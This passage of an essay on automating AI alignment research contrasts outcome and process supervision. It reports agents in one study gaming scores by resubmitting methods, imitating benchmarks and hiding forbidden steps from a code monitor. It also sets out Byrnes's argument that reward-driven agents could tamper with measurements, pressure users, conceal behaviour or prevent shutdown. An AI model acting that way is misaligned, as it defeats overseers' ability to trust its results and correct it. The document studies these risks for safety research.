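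Rewarding a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, so OpenAI tries to hide the reasoning from automated graders. However, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that graders did see it in some training of recent OpenAI models.

Supervising outcomes can correct mistakes that a whole field shares. Most physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. An overseer from that period might have approved careful steps towards measuring the aether's properties and rejected work that didn't assume it existed. Bowkis and colleagues use this history to show how experiments and new theory can eventually overturn poor collective judgement.

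In the 48-hour project, the judge approved the misleading change in experiment 7. A MONA agent would learn to make more such changes because its reward never includes the poor full-scale result. Developers could still use that result to find and fix the judge's fault, much as Farquhar and colleagues used hidden tests to evaluate their programming agent without rewarding it for passing them. If developers keep revising the judge until the full-scale results look good, they again select for whatever raises those results, but they do so through a few human decisions instead of thousands of training updates.

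### The danger of relying on the environment

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, see more promise in supervising outcomes. In their chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they expect future agents to learn mostly from measured effects in the world. For a user who wants to become fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and step count. A neural network would choose the combination and adjust it when the user was dissatisfied.

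Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that measurements such as a user's step count don't make a reward safe. An agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or a much more powerful one could force the user to exercise. Adding user feedback doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could pressure the user into giving good feedback. If every available combination of measurements rewards some dangerous behaviour, a better way of choosing among the combinations won't make the reward safe.

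Developers usually deal with faulty rewards by watching what an agent does, switching it off and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working for some time and to produce impressive and profitable systems. The approach would fail once an agent could foresee the correction and hide its behaviour or prevent the shutdown. The full-scale run in the 48-hour project is a useful check partly because the agent can't influence how engineers measure the result. The check would lose that advantage if the agent had access to the measuring equipment.

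Byrnes is writing about future agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. He thinks current language models are different because they take much of their behaviour from human writing. He reasons from the future agents' incentives, so experiments with today's models can't settle his argument. He doesn't favour MONA, which he considers too limiting because he thinks very capable systems will probably need long-term goals.

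### Alignment research with a measurable result

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and developers hope to automate more of this work. Some of it has quick, measurable results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) at Anthropic asked agents to reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery and invented facts, in small language models. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one processor and received scores on three to five benchmarks.

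For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (best possible score − original score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect, counts as 0.75. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of these scores across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

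The agents were scored on outcomes but also had to follow rules about process. Before each method ran, a monitor read its code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agents also had to describe each method before seeing its results. Even so, Chen and colleagues found and excluded cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, while others built training data that imitated the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the monitor. The true rate would be higher if the monitoring missed any cheating.

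For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Results from optimizing a single benchmark didn't carry over. The selected methods also mostly reduced the faults in simulated conversations and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflected luck. Starting agents from the human ideas didn't improve their results. These findings suggest that an overseer's foresight adds little when an agent can test an idea in half an hour, although all the agents had already read surveys of human research.

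### Alignment research without a timely check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes between work that aims to raise a number, ordinary science, and conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking about it. He is fairly optimistic about automating research that experiments or formal proofs can check, and wants to use it to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual research. One way is to study how an AI system behaves on questions with checkable answers, then predict how it will behave on the others. This tests the AI system as a whole, whereas the research lab Ought wants to supervise each step of the work.

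A commenter on Carlsmith's essay warned that capability research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, and that no amount of effort can reduce this risk. Developers can ultimately judge capability research by revenue or industrial output and try again after a failure, but they have to judge alignment research by fallible human opinion.

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, explain why some alignment questions have no safe final check. Suppose agents have to estimate whether a new system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Developers can't release a powerful system just to find out whether it causes a catastrophe, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and decide how much they can infer from these about the new system.

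Splitting the question into smaller steps, as Ought proposes, may not be enough. Some of the smaller questions still require difficult judgements, and correct answers can combine into a wrong conclusion. Suppose developers start with even odds that the system is safe, and agents produce ten papers whose results are each twice as likely if the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the probability that the system is unsafe falls to about 0.1 per cent. If all ten depend on the same assumption and are either all right or all wrong, they count as one paper and the probability is 33 per cent. A reviewer who approved each of these papers but treated them as independent would underestimate the probability that the system is unsafe by a factor of more than 300.

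To test whether agents can make such judgements, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. Developers could give an agent the records of an unfinished project and compare its conclusions with what the researchers eventually found. Developers could also use questions that experts can answer reliably but non-experts can't, and measure how much a supervision method helps the non-experts. Both tests would provide a known answer to check against, but only for questions that people can already answer.
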